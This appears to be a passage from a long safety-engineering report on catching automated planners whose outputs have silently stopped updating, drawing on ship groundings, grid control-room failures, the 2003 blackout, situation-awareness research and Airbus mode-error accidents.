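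A timer on the Rosco Poplar's position would not have detected the fault, since new coordinates kept arriving. A timer on the last change in the accuracy figure might have caught it well before the reef, because that figure had fluctuated all night and then stopped changing. This check suits only quantities that normally fluctuate, since a circuit breaker, for example, can correctly report "closed" for months.

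Age checks also miss old data with new timestamps, such as a database record stamped with the time it was last copied, and they depend on synchronized clocks.

### Whether the last computation succeeded

In a power control centre, the state estimator calculates voltages across the network from a model and live measurements. It adjusts its answer repeatedly until the answer settles, or converges. Contingency analysis then uses that estimate to predict what would happen if a line or generator failed. If the estimator doesn't converge, staff have only an old estimate of the network's state, and they need to know that it is old.

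A success flag shows when a solver has crashed or run out of time. For example, it would reveal a controller that is working through the remaining steps of its last feasible plan. It would not have helped much at Southwest Airlines, where a solver could finish successfully after the situation it was solving for had changed.

A solver can also converge when some of its data is missing. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) reports that the state estimator for the Texas grid converged more than 99.98% of the time in 2025, against a goal of 97%. Telemetry for the measurement points most critical to the estimator was available only 92.4% of the time. Estimators usually have more measurements than they need, so they can converge without some of them, but the solution then depends more on the model. NERC therefore suggests additional criteria,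 such as how much the solution differs from live readings. ERCOT (2026), which runs the Texas grid, includes "unacceptable" estimator solutions and lost communications among its examples of reportable events.

A flag is useful only if one component sets it correctly and another reads it. The Rosco Poplar's GPS unit reported good accuracy when it should have reported a fault. The Royal Majesty's receiver correctly marked its data invalid, but the autopilot did not check for the mark. After that grounding, the cruise line fitted a different receiver that blanks its position when it loses the satellites. The NTSB expected any such loss to set off the autopilot's position alarm immediately.

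Alarm software can fail too, and a control room is just as quiet when the software has stopped as when nothing is wrong. NERC's standard requires a monitor that alerts staff when the alarm processor fails. One common design uses a heartbeat, a signal that the processor must keep sending. The monitor can be part of the same system, but it must not fail along with the processor it monitors.

### How often control centres lose their tools

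NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counts 42 events in 2024 in which a North American control centre lost some or all of its monitoring and control functions, up from 33 in 2023. In 27, staff completely lost the ability to monitor or control their part of the grid. In 10, they lost the state estimator or contingency analysis, often because of errors in how their software modelled neighbouring networks. Some causes were mundane, such as an expired software licence, which could cut the link between two control centres. One organisation lost all monitoring and control after it replaced a failed clock and set up the time signal incorrectly.

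None of the 42 events cut off any customers, generators or transmission lines. From 2020 to 2024, outages lasted 77 minutes on average and the tools were available 99.992% of the time. NERC's 2026 edition, which the American Public Power Association (2026) summarised in June, found that the grid as a whole remained reliable in 2025. Texas RE reviewed five losses of control-centre systems that year, which lasted about 79 minutes on average.

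These figures probably undercount partial failures. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) explains that since April 2019 the mandatory rule has clearly covered only complete losses lasting at least 30 minutes. Reports of lost estimators or contingency analysis fell 60% from 2018 to 2020, and NERC thinks organisations had concluded they no longer needed to report them. Those losses made up 47% of events in 2018–2020 but 24% in 2024. Some of that fall may be real improvement, but the reports alone can't show how much.

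The undercount matters here because a failed estimator resembles a stuck solution much more than a blank screen does. Staff notice a blank screen, but if an estimator converges on a wrong answer and nobody realises, the event is missing from the statistics and those hours count as good in the availability figure.

### Runs of rejected measurements

A filter that screens its inputs, as the HAKUTO-R lander's did, can count how many readings it has rejected in a row. If it rejects readings more than three standard deviations from the expected value, and the errors are independent, the chance of rejecting three good readings in a row is 0.0027³, or about 1 in 50 million. At one reading a second, an alarm after three consecutive rejections would go off falsely about once every 19 months. It would detect a jump in the readings like the one at the crater rim within three seconds.

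A run of rejected sensor readings, like a single one, doesn't show whether the sensor or the estimate is wrong. A person or another instrument has to determine which.

This check misses slow errors. A position that drifts at half a knot moves about 26 centimetres between one-second readings, so the filter accepts each reading and follows the drift. The count of rejected measurements also stays at zero if no measurements arrive, so a display should show the number accepted beside it.

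### Comparison with an independent source

The Rosco Poplar's pilot compared displays, and the two electronic charts agreed with each other and with the pilot's own tablet. But all three showed the output of the same GPS unit, because the pilot had not set up the tablet to work independently and it took its position through the ship's AIS transponder.

Algebra shows why this comparison was worthless. Let x be the true position, e the error of the shared source, and a and b the small errors that the two displays add, respectively.

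first display − second display = (x + e + a) − (x + e + b) = a − b

The shared error e cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other, whether it is ten metres or ten miles. Agreement between the displays therefore shows that both are working, but it is no evidence that the position is correct. If the second reading comes from an independent source with its own error c, the difference is e + a − c, so a large e becomes visible.

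At 03:01 the second mate also cross-checked the ship's position using the range and bearing of a lighthouse, but read both from the electronic chart. The chart had calculated them from the false GPS position, so the result put the ship on its track. A range measured by radar or a bearing taken by eye would have been an independent check. The traffic service ashore was also watching the position broadcast by the ship's transponder. When that position jumped and a grounding alert appeared, the operator took it for a system error and didn't reach the ship until 03:36.

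By 02:35 the radar screen showed independent evidence of the error. The Camellia Island was a few miles ahead. Radar measures another ship's distance and direction directly, while the AIS symbol marks the position that ship transmits. The radar echo and the symbol should coincide, as they had at 02:18, but they were now apart because the radar was placing its own ship in the wrong position. From about 02:56 the ship carrying the radar was also in the red sector of the light ahead.

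Whether two sources are independent depends on the fault. Comparing two GPS receivers with separate antennas can reveal a broken cable on one, but jamming could make both give false positions or none. For each pair of readings, the operator or designer has to trace both back to the sensors and ask which single failure would corrupt them together. On the Royal Majesty, the loss of the GPS signal corrupted both positions that the alarm compared. The NTSB suggested that such an autopilot might take several independent GPS inputs, or continuously compare GPS with Loran-C.

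### Where to set the alarm

Two healthy sources never agree exactly, so somebody has to decide how large a difference counts as a warning.

Suppose the planner's position drifts at 0.5 knots, about the rate on the Royal Majesty, and an officer compares it with an independent fix every half hour. Assume the differences are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.25 nautical miles when nothing is wrong.

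An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off at 0.75 miles, which the drift reaches after 0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5 hours. A healthy difference exceeds that limit, in either direction, with probability 0.0027, so 48 comparisons a day produce about one false alarm every eight days. An alarm set at two standard deviations goes off at 0.5 miles, which the drift reaches after an hour, but the probability of a false alarm rises to 0.0455 per comparison, or about two a day.

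Random error can set off the alarm a little early or late. The table gives the chance that the alarm has sounded by a given time if the drift starts just after a comparison. It also includes a rule that sounds the alarm only after two successive differences beyond two standard deviations on the same side.

| Alarm rule | Sounded by 1 hour | By 1.5 hours | By 2 hours | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
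| One difference beyond 0.75 miles | 18% | 59% | 93% | About one in 8 days |
| One difference beyond 0.5 miles | 58% | 93% | Over 99% | About two a day |
| Two in a row beyond 0.5 miles, same side | 8% | 43% | 84% | About one in 3 weeks |

Lowering the alarm limit from three standard deviations to two raises the alarm about half an hour sooner, during which the ship would drift another quarter of a mile. It also produces about fifteen times as many false alarms, each of which takes an officer away from the window. In mid-ocean a quarter of a mile is negligible, so the higher limit is clearly better. The chance that any one alarm is true also depends on how rare the fault is.

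The independence assumption is the weakest. If the officer mistakes one buoy for another, or the two sources use slightly different map references, every comparison is off in the same direction. The two-in-a-row rule then gives far more false alarms than the table shows.

None of these settings would have suited the Rosco Poplar. The plan was to pass 0.8 miles from the Bond Reef beacon, so an alarm at 0.75 miles would have come when the margin was almost gone. The position error was growing faster than in the example, at about 1.2 knots over the last 19 minutes. The ship's procedures recommended a proper cross-check at least every 30 minutes in such waters. Counting from 02:18, when the pilot took over, checks at 30-minute intervals would have come at 02:48, when the error was around half a mile, and at 03:18, after the ship had passed the reef.

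Near a hazard, then, the operator needs more frequent checks, better fixes, or both. Checking every ten minutes triples the number of false alarms if the limit stays the same. Better fixes allow a tighter limit without changing the false-alarm rate. If the standard deviation falls to 0.1 miles, a limit of three standard deviations is only 0.3 miles, which the half-knot drift reaches in 36 minutes.

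### Comparing forecasts with events

Every plan implies forecasts, such as that a ship will pass a certain buoy at 21:30 or that a crew will be in Denver by noon. Execution monitoring means checking those forecasts while the plan runs. It is the most demanding check, because somebody has to record what the plan expected and observe what happened, but it can catch failures that don't show up in the planner's inputs.

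For example, the software in the Tempe car repeatedly classified the pedestrian as a stationary object, and each time the next measurements showed her somewhere else. A program that saved each forecast of her position and compared it with the next measurement would have found repeated failures. The block-pushing planner that stalled while predicting progress would have failed the same check within a few steps.

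*Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2003) describes two assistants built for this purpose. One monitored Army units with hundreds of soldiers, robots and vehicles, and the other monitored a handful of ground and air robots. Each compared the team's plan with incoming reports and alerted a human controller when, for instance, a team member was late or out of position. They could also warn of projected violations. The plan helped them filter the reports, because an event that ruins one plan may be irrelevant to another.

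Detecting deviations was easier than deciding which ones warranted an alert. If an assistant raises an alert for every possible problem, its user soon ignores it. The paper cites a study of a pediatric intensive care unit in which 86% of alarms were false. Repeated alerts are also a nuisance. A vehicle that falls steadily further behind could set off a new alert every minute without adding any new information.

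Wilkins and colleagues therefore had their assistants estimate each alert's value to the user and use that estimate to decide whether and how to present it. A small delay might be worth mentioning to a controller with nothing else to do but not to one under attack. Domain experts judged fewer than 10% of the alerts unwanted. This is encouraging, but the experts rated only the alerts that appeared, so we can't tell how many useful ones the assistants held back.

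Wilkins and colleagues rely on team members reporting their own state, for example by GPS. They contrast this with a method by Kaminka and others that infers what team members are doing from their observable actions. Reports are simpler to use, but an agent with a stuck solution may report a false position as correct. On the Royal Majesty, a monitor fed by the GPS receiver would have shown for hours that the voyage was going to plan. Comparing the plan with what happened works only if the evidence of what happened comes from outside the planner.

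It also works only if something observable happens before the harm does. Targeting staff who plan a strike from an old record may get no contradicting result until the missile lands. In that case, they can learn that the record is outdated only by checking the site again before the strike.

### A one-minute routine

Before using the following routine, the operator needs to know how old each input can safely be and how much the independent source normally differs from the planner.

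1. Find the oldest input in use and the time of the snapshot behind the current plan. Compare both with a clock outside the system.
2. Check that the last computation succeeded and that the alarm system's heartbeat is running.
3. Look for three or more rejected measurements in a row, or for measurements that have stopped arriving.
4. Take one reading that doesn't pass through the planner. Write it down before looking at the planner's figure, then compare the two.
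5. Look for the event that the plan said should have happened by now. Then write down the next one and its time.

At 02:35, the Rosco Poplar would have passed the first two steps, with a fresh position and a normal accuracy figure. It would have failed the fourth, a comparison of the Camellia Island's radar echo with its AIS symbol, more than half an hour before it reached the reef. The plan called for Bond Reef's light to pass well clear to port, but the master later watched a flashing white light move from the port bow to almost dead ahead and assumed it was some other light.

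## Keeping the operator's picture of the situation accurate

The master of the Rosco Poplar did not recognise Bond Reef's light because it was not where the plan showed it. A check can reveal that a planner's solution has stopped updating only if the operator's own picture of the situation is accurate enough for the result to look wrong, and that picture can also stop updating.

### Three levels of awareness

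Researchers call this picture situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley's widely used definition divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A stuck solution can undermine all three at once. A loss at any level delays hazard detection and weakens intervention, according to *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026).

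| Level | How a stuck solution defeats it | On the Royal Majesty |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Old data look current | The coordinates had changed each time an officer copied them to the chart |
| Comprehension | The plan looks sensible, because the planner's estimate agrees with it | The display showed the ship on track, so a missing buoy seemed to be a radar problem |
| Projection | The forecast comes from the planner itself | The chief officer expected the BA buoy at a place and time that fitted the false track, and accepted another radar target as the buoy |

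An officer on that bridge could have answered questions at every level without hesitating, but the answers would have been wrong about the real ship because they matched what the screen showed.

The second officer disregarded the fishing boats' radio calls, which were correct, because they were too far from what he expected. The HAKUTO-R lander's filter rejected correct altitude readings for a similar reason.

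### Complacency and being out of the loop

Complacency means checking automation too rarely because it has worked well so far. In an extreme case, the operator of the Uber car in Tempe was streaming a television show while the car drove.

A person who is out of the loop may look at the right display at the right moment and still not understand it, because they took no part in the decisions behind it or no longer get the feedback that manual work would give them. *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that Endsley and Kiris's 1995 paper on the problem was mainly about a loop of information rather than control. The master of the Royal Majesty could have ordered a new course at any time on June 10, and he came to the bridge to check, but he lacked correct information about where the ship was.

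Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, treats poor vigilance and misplaced trust as one cause of being out of the loop, alongside changes in feedback and a shift from active to passive processing. It still helps to keep complacency separate, because it needs a different remedy. Suppose an operator compares the planner with raw data every T minutes, and each comparison reveals a stuck solution with probability p. If the fault starts at a random moment and the comparisons are independent, then

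average time to detection = T × (1/p − 1/2)

Complacency makes T longer, and being out of the loop makes p smaller. The figures below are invented to show the size of each effect.

| Time between checks | Chance that a check reveals the fault | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 90% | 6 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 30% | 28 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 30% | 85 minutes |

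Someone who checks every ten minutes but understands little takes longer to find the fault than someone who checks every half hour and understands well, so reminders to check more often solve only part of the problem. The formula also underestimates this delay, because a person who has explained away one odd reading will probably explain away the next. If the check uses the same source as the planner, p is zero and checking more often doesn't help.

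How much people look away varies more than the Tempe crash might suggest. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier research on partly automated driving as mixed, with some studies recording a marked increase in glances away from the road.

Programmers who supervise AI coding agents struggle to understand the code as well as to stay attentive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that they become distant from the code they have to review, and then struggle to find and fix even simple faults. The evidence includes developers' own accounts of the work, which some find mind-numbing.

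### Does more automation mean less awareness?

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had students do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that helped with the decisions or made them. They varied how much control the students kept, and then the system failed. Low awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and awareness depended heavily on how much control the students had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause of low awareness.

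Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined this experiment with 17 others that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so they ranked the conditions in each one and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. Tau is +1 if more automation always went with a higher result, −1 if it always went with a lower one, and 0 if there was no relation.

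| Result | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance of the task by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by the participants | 12 | −0.24 |

The last of these just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the one for awareness just reached it. For Endsley and Kiris's experiment alone, tau was −0.84 for both recovery and awareness. But the results for awareness were mixed across experiments. With more automation, awareness fell in five, showed no effect in four and rose in two. One of those two was *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a later experiment by Endsley and Kaber.

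Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the harm is greatest when automation chooses actions as well as analysing information. Six experiments compared systems of these two kinds, and the correlation with recovery was −0.90, but only two of the six measured recovery, and members of the meta-analysis team ran both. In one of those two, recovery got worse with more automation while measured awareness stayed the same. The distinction is a sensible guide for designers, but the evidence for it is thin.

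Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, question whether anyone can practically use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system.

The recovery figures come from complete breakdowns, after which people had to resume the task by hand. An operator with a stuck solution has the further difficulty of first noticing that something is wrong.

### Drones that kept to an old plan

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) came closer to that situation in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones through two 30-minute missions. Headquarters added and cancelled targets, threats appeared and drones broke down, with 7 such changes in the easier mission and 13 in the harder one. The operator had to change the plan in response. At the highest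 of four levels of automation, a drone would fire on its planned target, even if headquarters had already cancelled it, unless the operator stopped the drone in the 30 seconds before it fired.

Mitchell and colleagues measured how long drones spent waiting, or doing something useless or wrong, until the operator dealt with them. They attributed 63% of this time in the easier mission, and 72% in the harder one, to the operator not noticing that a drone needed attention. The rest passed while the operator was giving commands or busy with another drone. They argue from this that one person can supervise only a limited number of vehicles, however capable the vehicles are.

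The percentage for "unnoticed" delays may be too high, because that category held any delay that fitted neither of the others and could include needs the operator knew about and put off. Unnoticed time correlated at −0.89 with the mission score, but part of that correlation follows from the scoring, because a missed target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds of waiting.

In this study, operators with the highest level of automation had the least waiting time and the best awareness ratings, which the researchers had not expected. In the harder mission, the worst results came from a level that forecast busy periods and recommended ways to relieve them. Its users tried to perfect the schedule for the whole mission and became overloaded. Many planned from the timeline and rarely looked at the map.

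Operators destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the harder mission. Mitchell and colleagues found no significant difference between levels of automation, but with three people at each level, they could have detected only a very large difference.

### Cars that missed a hazard and gave no warning

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on silent failures in which 48 people used a driving simulator whose automated driving failed six times. Each time, the car missed a hazard and drove on without warning. A quarter of the drivers had no extra display. The others saw graphics laid over the road ahead that showed boxes around the objects the car had detected, its planned path, or both. During a failure, the hazard had no box or the planned path ran into it.

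Drivers failed to take over in 32 of the 218 events counted, or about 15%. With six events each, the 48 drivers should have produced 288 events, so the rate across all events may be different. Drivers who did take over had little time to spare, with an average lead of 1.1 seconds.

Compared with no display, the boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness by 0.6 points, where the average rating was 5.2 and the highest was 7. Drivers rated their awareness lower with the boxes and path together than with the boxes alone. The planned path raised trust by about 16 points, with ratings running from 0 to 91, although the path led into the hazard in every failure. Drivers may have been responding to the rest of the journey, when the path was correct. Still, the result suggests that showing people the plan does not necessarily make them suspicious of a bad one.

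Wang and colleagues found no significant direct effect of the displays on whether drivers took over, but their analysis suggests that the displays helped indirectly by improving awareness. However, the drivers rated their own awareness after each event, and a driver who has just avoided a crash has good reason to give a high rating. The paper's results section also reports lower awareness at night than by day, while its discussion section reports the opposite.

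### What frequent failures can show about rare ones

Drivers in that simulator faced a failure about every five minutes and had practised on one beforehand, whereas a ship's officer may go years without seeing a serious position fault.

Laboratory tasks are good for comparing two displays, or two levels of automation, under the same conditions. They can also show that a problem exists even among people who are alert and expecting trouble. If drivers who have practised a silent failure still miss some, drivers who have never seen one will probably miss more. But half an hour in a simulator can't show how closely someone watches a system after a year without a fault. Endsley argues that people become less likely to notice critical information as automation becomes more reliable, in which case experiments with frequent failures underestimate the danger.

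More participants would help, but surprise is hard to study because only the first failure is unexpected, so each person provides one observation. With 12 people per display and a true success rate of 85%, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 12), or about 10 percentage points. The estimate could easily be off by 20 points, which is more than most display improvements are likely to achieve.

Accident reports have the opposite weakness. The operators in them were really surprised, but nobody writes a report when an officer notices the fault and switches receivers.

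### Measuring awareness

The best-known method for measuring an operator's picture of the situation is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unexpected moment, blanks the displays and asks questions such as where the nearest ship is and where it will be in five minutes. The answers show what the person knew at that moment, without the benefit of hindsight. But the method needs a simulation that can be paused, the interruptions may change how people do the task, and people learn from the questions what to watch. It also tests memory, so it can penalise someone who hasn't memorised a figure but knows where to look it up.

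When the planner has stopped updating, the experimenter must score the operator's answers about the situation against the simulated world. The GPS display on the Royal Majesty showed the wrong position, but an officer who relied on it would have scored well if his answers had been checked against that display.

Real-time probes ask questions without freezing the task. Mitchell and colleagues sent operators a question through a chat window about every two minutes, and each answer took no more than four keystrokes. The team dropped the probe scores, which disagreed with observers' ratings. A busy operator may answer late or not at all, and the researchers used response times as a measure of workload. The observers' ratings were also an imperfect standard, because they counted missed targets and waiting time, which also measure performance.

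Eye tracking works continuously and doesn't require asking operators questions, but it records where they look, not what they understand. The Royal Majesty's officers, for example, looked at the GPS screen every hour and did not notice the letters "SOL" and "DR".

A display can also change how operators scan the screen without improving their understanding. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators on simultaneous tasks, some of which the automation could take over. Displays that explained the automation's state and reasons changed how the aviators scanned the screen. But the aviators understood and predicted the situation better, and had a lower workload, when the displays left the explanation out.

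Asking people to rate their own awareness is easy, and both Vogl and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did so. But self-ratings are seriously flawed here, because someone who trusts a solution that has stopped updating will sincerely report that they understand the situation. Smith (2025) notes in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* that measuring awareness in real time outside the laboratory is still difficult. Operators therefore can't count on an instrument to warn them when their picture is wrong.

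### Four practices

**An operator who forms an estimate before looking at the planner's has something to compare it with.** If a radar fix put a ship at a known point at noon and it has made 14 knots since, then at 1:30 p.m. it should be about 21 miles farther along its course, give or take a couple of miles for current. An officer can write that down before checking the display. The estimate has to start from an independent fix, because one that starts from the planner's last position carries over the planner's error.

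Only indirect evidence suggests that making an estimate first helps people catch a stuck planner. Endsley and Kiris's result favours active processing, and Onnasch and colleagues make a similar argument from the generation effect, the finding that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they read. Neither work tested whether an initial estimate helps with stuck planners.

**Scheduled checks of raw data** counter complacency because operators look at set times, however much they trust the machine. Shorter intervals can catch errors sooner, but a schedule alone is not enough. The Royal Majesty's officers plotted the ship's position every hour but took it from the faulty receiver every time. An instruction to "check the position" permits that, so the schedule should name the source, such as a radar range to a particular lighthouse. None of these experiments compared scheduled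 checks with checks at the operator's discretion.

Periods of manual control make the operator gather information and make decisions again, and they help preserve manual skill. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* examines alternating control between the person and the computer for periods of varying length. Endsley and Kiris's experiment supports keeping some control with the human. Onnasch and colleagues recommend involving operators in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from a failure matters.

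Manual work adds to the operator's workload, however. The drone operators with the least automation reported a high workload even in the easier mission, and their awareness was no better than that of the operators with the most. Operators should therefore do manual work in quiet periods, and they should probably choose the moment themselves. Army aviators understood the situation much better when they decided when to hand over a task than when the system forced the change.

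**Operators can say aloud what the planner should do next**, as pilots and ships' officers often do by custom. The argument is that a spoken prediction requires projection, the third of Endsley's levels of situation awareness, and gives colleagues something definite to check. These experiments did not test the practice. It is also easy to do badly, since an operator who reads the next waypoint off the screen only repeats the planner's forecast.

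A useful prediction includes a time, an observation from outside the planner, and what the crew will do if they don't make that observation by then. On the Royal Majesty, the second officer might have told the lookout that the BB buoy should be in sight by 21:45, and that if it wasn't, he would plot a Loran-C position and call the master. He would then have found it much harder to attribute a missing buoy to poor radar reflection.

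## Preventing and catching mode-switch failures

An operator has to know which mode a planner is in to predict what it will do next. On some airliners of the early 1990s, for example, a hard push on the control column disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but in two modes the autopilot stayed on and worked against the push. An operator who is wrong about the mode can take a sensible action that has the wrong effect, even though nothing has broken.

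### Four kinds of failure

| What happens to the mode | Example | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| It changes by itself | An airliner near Paris in 1994 went slightly over a speed limit, and its flight system changed modes | An announcement that the operator can't miss |
| It changes as a side effect of another action | A pilot landing at Nagoya in 1994 accidentally triggered a lever that commands a climb | Controls that people don't operate by accident |
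| It fails to change when commanded | The same crew tried to cancel the climb mode, but it stayed on | A display of the mode in force and how to leave it |
| Someone leaves it on after its purpose has passed | A grid analyst in 2003 turned off a program's timer for a repair and forgot to turn it back on | A time limit |

The aircraft near Paris was an Airbus A310 approaching Orly airport. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), Japan's report on the Nagoya crash, includes the French investigators' preliminary account. The captain was flying by hand with the automatic throttle on. The crew had already selected 4,000 feet, the altitude they would climb to if they abandoned the landing. When they extended the flaps, the aircraft was 2 knots too fast for the new setting. The flight system switched from its descent mode to one that aims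 for the selected altitude, so the engines added power during the approach.

The crew did not recognise the change. They reduced power, and the pilot's trim control then moved the stabiliser, the main horizontal surface of the tail, nearly to its nose-up limit. When power increased again, the nose rose to 59 degrees and the aircraft stalled. The crew recovered at 830 feet and landed safely. Aviation Safety Network's *Loss of control Accident Airbus A310-325 YR-LCA, Saturday 24 September 1994* reports that French investigators later also blamed a rushed approach and poor teamwork. The investigators added that it was hard to understand why a protection against excessive speed would increase thrust.

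Researchers call it an automation surprise when a system behaves differently from what its operator expects. Much of the early evidence came from airline pilots. Sarter and Woods (1993) collected pilots' experiences with flight management systems, the computers that plan and help fly an airliner's route, and tested pilots' understanding in an experiment. The pilots could generally make the system do routine tasks, but many had gaps in their knowledge of how its modes worked or lost track of what it was doing, especially when something unusual happened and time was short.

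Sarter and Woods argue in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that every extra mode gives the operator another way to do the job, but also something else to learn and keep track of. If designers add modes without helping operators track them, they create new kinds of error. The chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* therefore treats a mode error as a joint breakdown of person and machine, in which the person has lost track of the mode and the device responds differently to the same input in different modes.

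### A timer left off before the 2003 blackout

On August 14, 2003, the power failed across parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. The blackout began in the Ohio territory of the utility FirstEnergy. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was responsible for monitoring the grid's reliability there, but its main tools for doing so were not working for most of the afternoon.

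One of these tools was a state estimator, which calculates voltages and power flows from live measurements and a network model that lists which lines are in service. If a line has failed but is still listed as in service, the calculated flows won't match the measured ones. The estimator then either finds no solution or produces one with a large error. Contingency analysis, which predicts the effects of further failures, can't run properly without a good solution.

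The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructed what happened to MISO's estimator, which normally ran every five minutes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | The estimator produces a bad solution because its list includes a line that is out of service |
| 13:00–13:07 | An analyst corrects the list and gets good results by running the estimator and contingency analysis by hand. He had turned off the five-minute timer to find the fault. He forgets to turn it back on, and goes to lunch |
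| 14:02 | The Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio touches a tree and shuts down |
| About 14:40 | Staff discover that the timer is off and turn it on, but the estimator fails because its list still includes Stuart–Atlanta |
| 15:05 | FirstEnergy loses the first of three major lines |
| 15:09 | An engineer suspects Stuart–Atlanta, but the MISO operator mistakenly says that it is in service |
| 15:29 | The operator calls PJM, the neighbouring grid coordinator, and they establish that the line is out |
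| 15:41 | The estimator and contingency analysis have both worked when run by hand |
| 16:04 | Both are running automatically again |
| 16:06 | The cascade of failures begins |

The task force considers the tools effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04, but the forgotten timer accounts for only part of that. With the timer on, the estimator would have failed by about 14:07, within five minutes of the Stuart–Atlanta outage, and staff would have known about the problem 33 minutes sooner. After the estimator failed at 14:40, they needed 61 minutes to get a good contingency analysis, which they had at 15:41, 36 minutes after FirstEnergy's first major line failed. If the work had taken just as long starting at 14:07, they would have had one at about 15:08, three minutes after the line failed. This rough estimate suggests that the timer delayed the analysis by about half an hour at a bad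 moment, and that wrong information about lines caused the rest of the delay.

The estimator was also only one cause of the blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* lists nine. Five concern FirstEnergy's control room, where the alarm software stopped working at 14:14 and the operators didn't realise for more than an hour. A sixth is that FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines. The other three concern MISO and PJM, including MISO's failure to connect the status of important lines to its estimator.

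NERC maintains that removing any one of the nine could have prevented the blackout. A working estimator would have done so only if FirstEnergy had acted on a warning from MISO. That is plausible but uncertain, because FirstEnergy's operators spent the afternoon using outdated information to dismiss what others told them about the grid.

### Pilots pushing against a go-around

Two crews lost control of Airbus aircraft after pushing the nose down while the autopilot was in go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing and climb away.

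An airliner's tail has two surfaces that raise or lower the nose. The control column moves the elevators, which are hinged at the back of the tail. The autopilot can also tilt the whole horizontal stabiliser, which is more powerful than the elevators, to hold a steady flight path. On the A310 and the A300-600, pushing the column with a force of about 15 kilograms disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but not in the go-around and landing modes. In those modes, the pilot's push moved the elevators nose-down while the autopilot tilted the stabiliser nose-up to keep the aircraft on its planned path.

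The Japanese report summarises the German investigators' findings on the Interflug A310 incident at Moscow on February 11, 1991. Air traffic control told the crew to go around, and they selected go-around mode at 1,275 feet. The lightly loaded aircraft climbed steeply, so the pilot pushed the column forward. The autopilot responded by tilting the stabiliser until it was 12 degrees nose-up while the elevators were 14 degrees nose-down.

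The autopilot then changed by itself to a mode for levelling off at the selected altitude. In that mode a push did disconnect it, and because the pilot was still pushing, it switched off and left the stabiliser where it was. With the engines at high power, the nose rose to 88 degrees, almost vertical, and the speed fell to 30 knots. The aircraft stalled, dropped to 1,487 feet and climbed again.

This cycle continued until the fourth climb, which reached 11,755 feet. The crew still thought the autopilot was on and did not know the stabiliser was out of position. They regained control after reducing thrust and unintentionally activating the electric trim, which moved the stabiliser back. Nobody was hurt.

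China Airlines Flight 140, an A300-600R with 271 people aboard, crashed at Nagoya on the evening of April 26, 1994. The first officer was flying the approach by hand when, at 20:14:05 and about 1,070 feet, he accidentally triggered the go-around lever. Thrust rose and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path. The captain noticed, told him to disengage go-around mode, and warned him twice more that it was on.

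At 20:14:18 one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The voice recording doesn't establish who did it or why, but the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought they may have wanted help getting back to the descent path. Go-around mode was still on, so the autopilots commanded a climb. On the captain's instructions, the first officer kept pushing the nose down. In 18 seconds the stabiliser moved from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit. The autopilots were on for about 30 seconds, and when they disengaged, the stabiliser stayed where it was.

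At 20:14:57 the aircraft's automatic stall protection increased thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over a few seconds later. At first he seems to have tried to continue the landing, but he then decided to go around and added more thrust. According to the NTSB (1994), the nose reached 52 degrees and the speed fell to 78 knots. The aircraft stalled and hit the ground at 20:15:45, 100 seconds after the first officer triggered the lever. Seven people survived.

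*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, attributes mode problems to difficulty identifying the current mode, understanding its behaviour and making predictions. The captain at Nagoya had identified the mode correctly and said so three times. In the Commission's view, neither pilot sufficiently understood how to change the mode or what the autopilot would do if they pushed against it. Even a clear label on a display does not give a pilot that knowledge.

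The crew's manual described pushing against the autopilot as a protection in case the autopilot misbehaved, but also warned pilots not to do it when the autopilot was working normally. It gave no criteria for telling the two situations apart.

The crew also had no audible warning that the stabiliser was moving. Airbus had designed one that worked in both manual and automatic flight. During certification, British authorities asked for it to sound less during automatic landings, and Airbus disabled it whenever the autopilot was in command. Two wheels in the cockpit turned as the stabiliser moved, but they were not always in the pilots' view, and the cockpit was dark. The NTSB thought the crash would probably not have happened if the autopilot had disconnected when the pilot pushed, or if an alert had shown that the stabiliser was moving.

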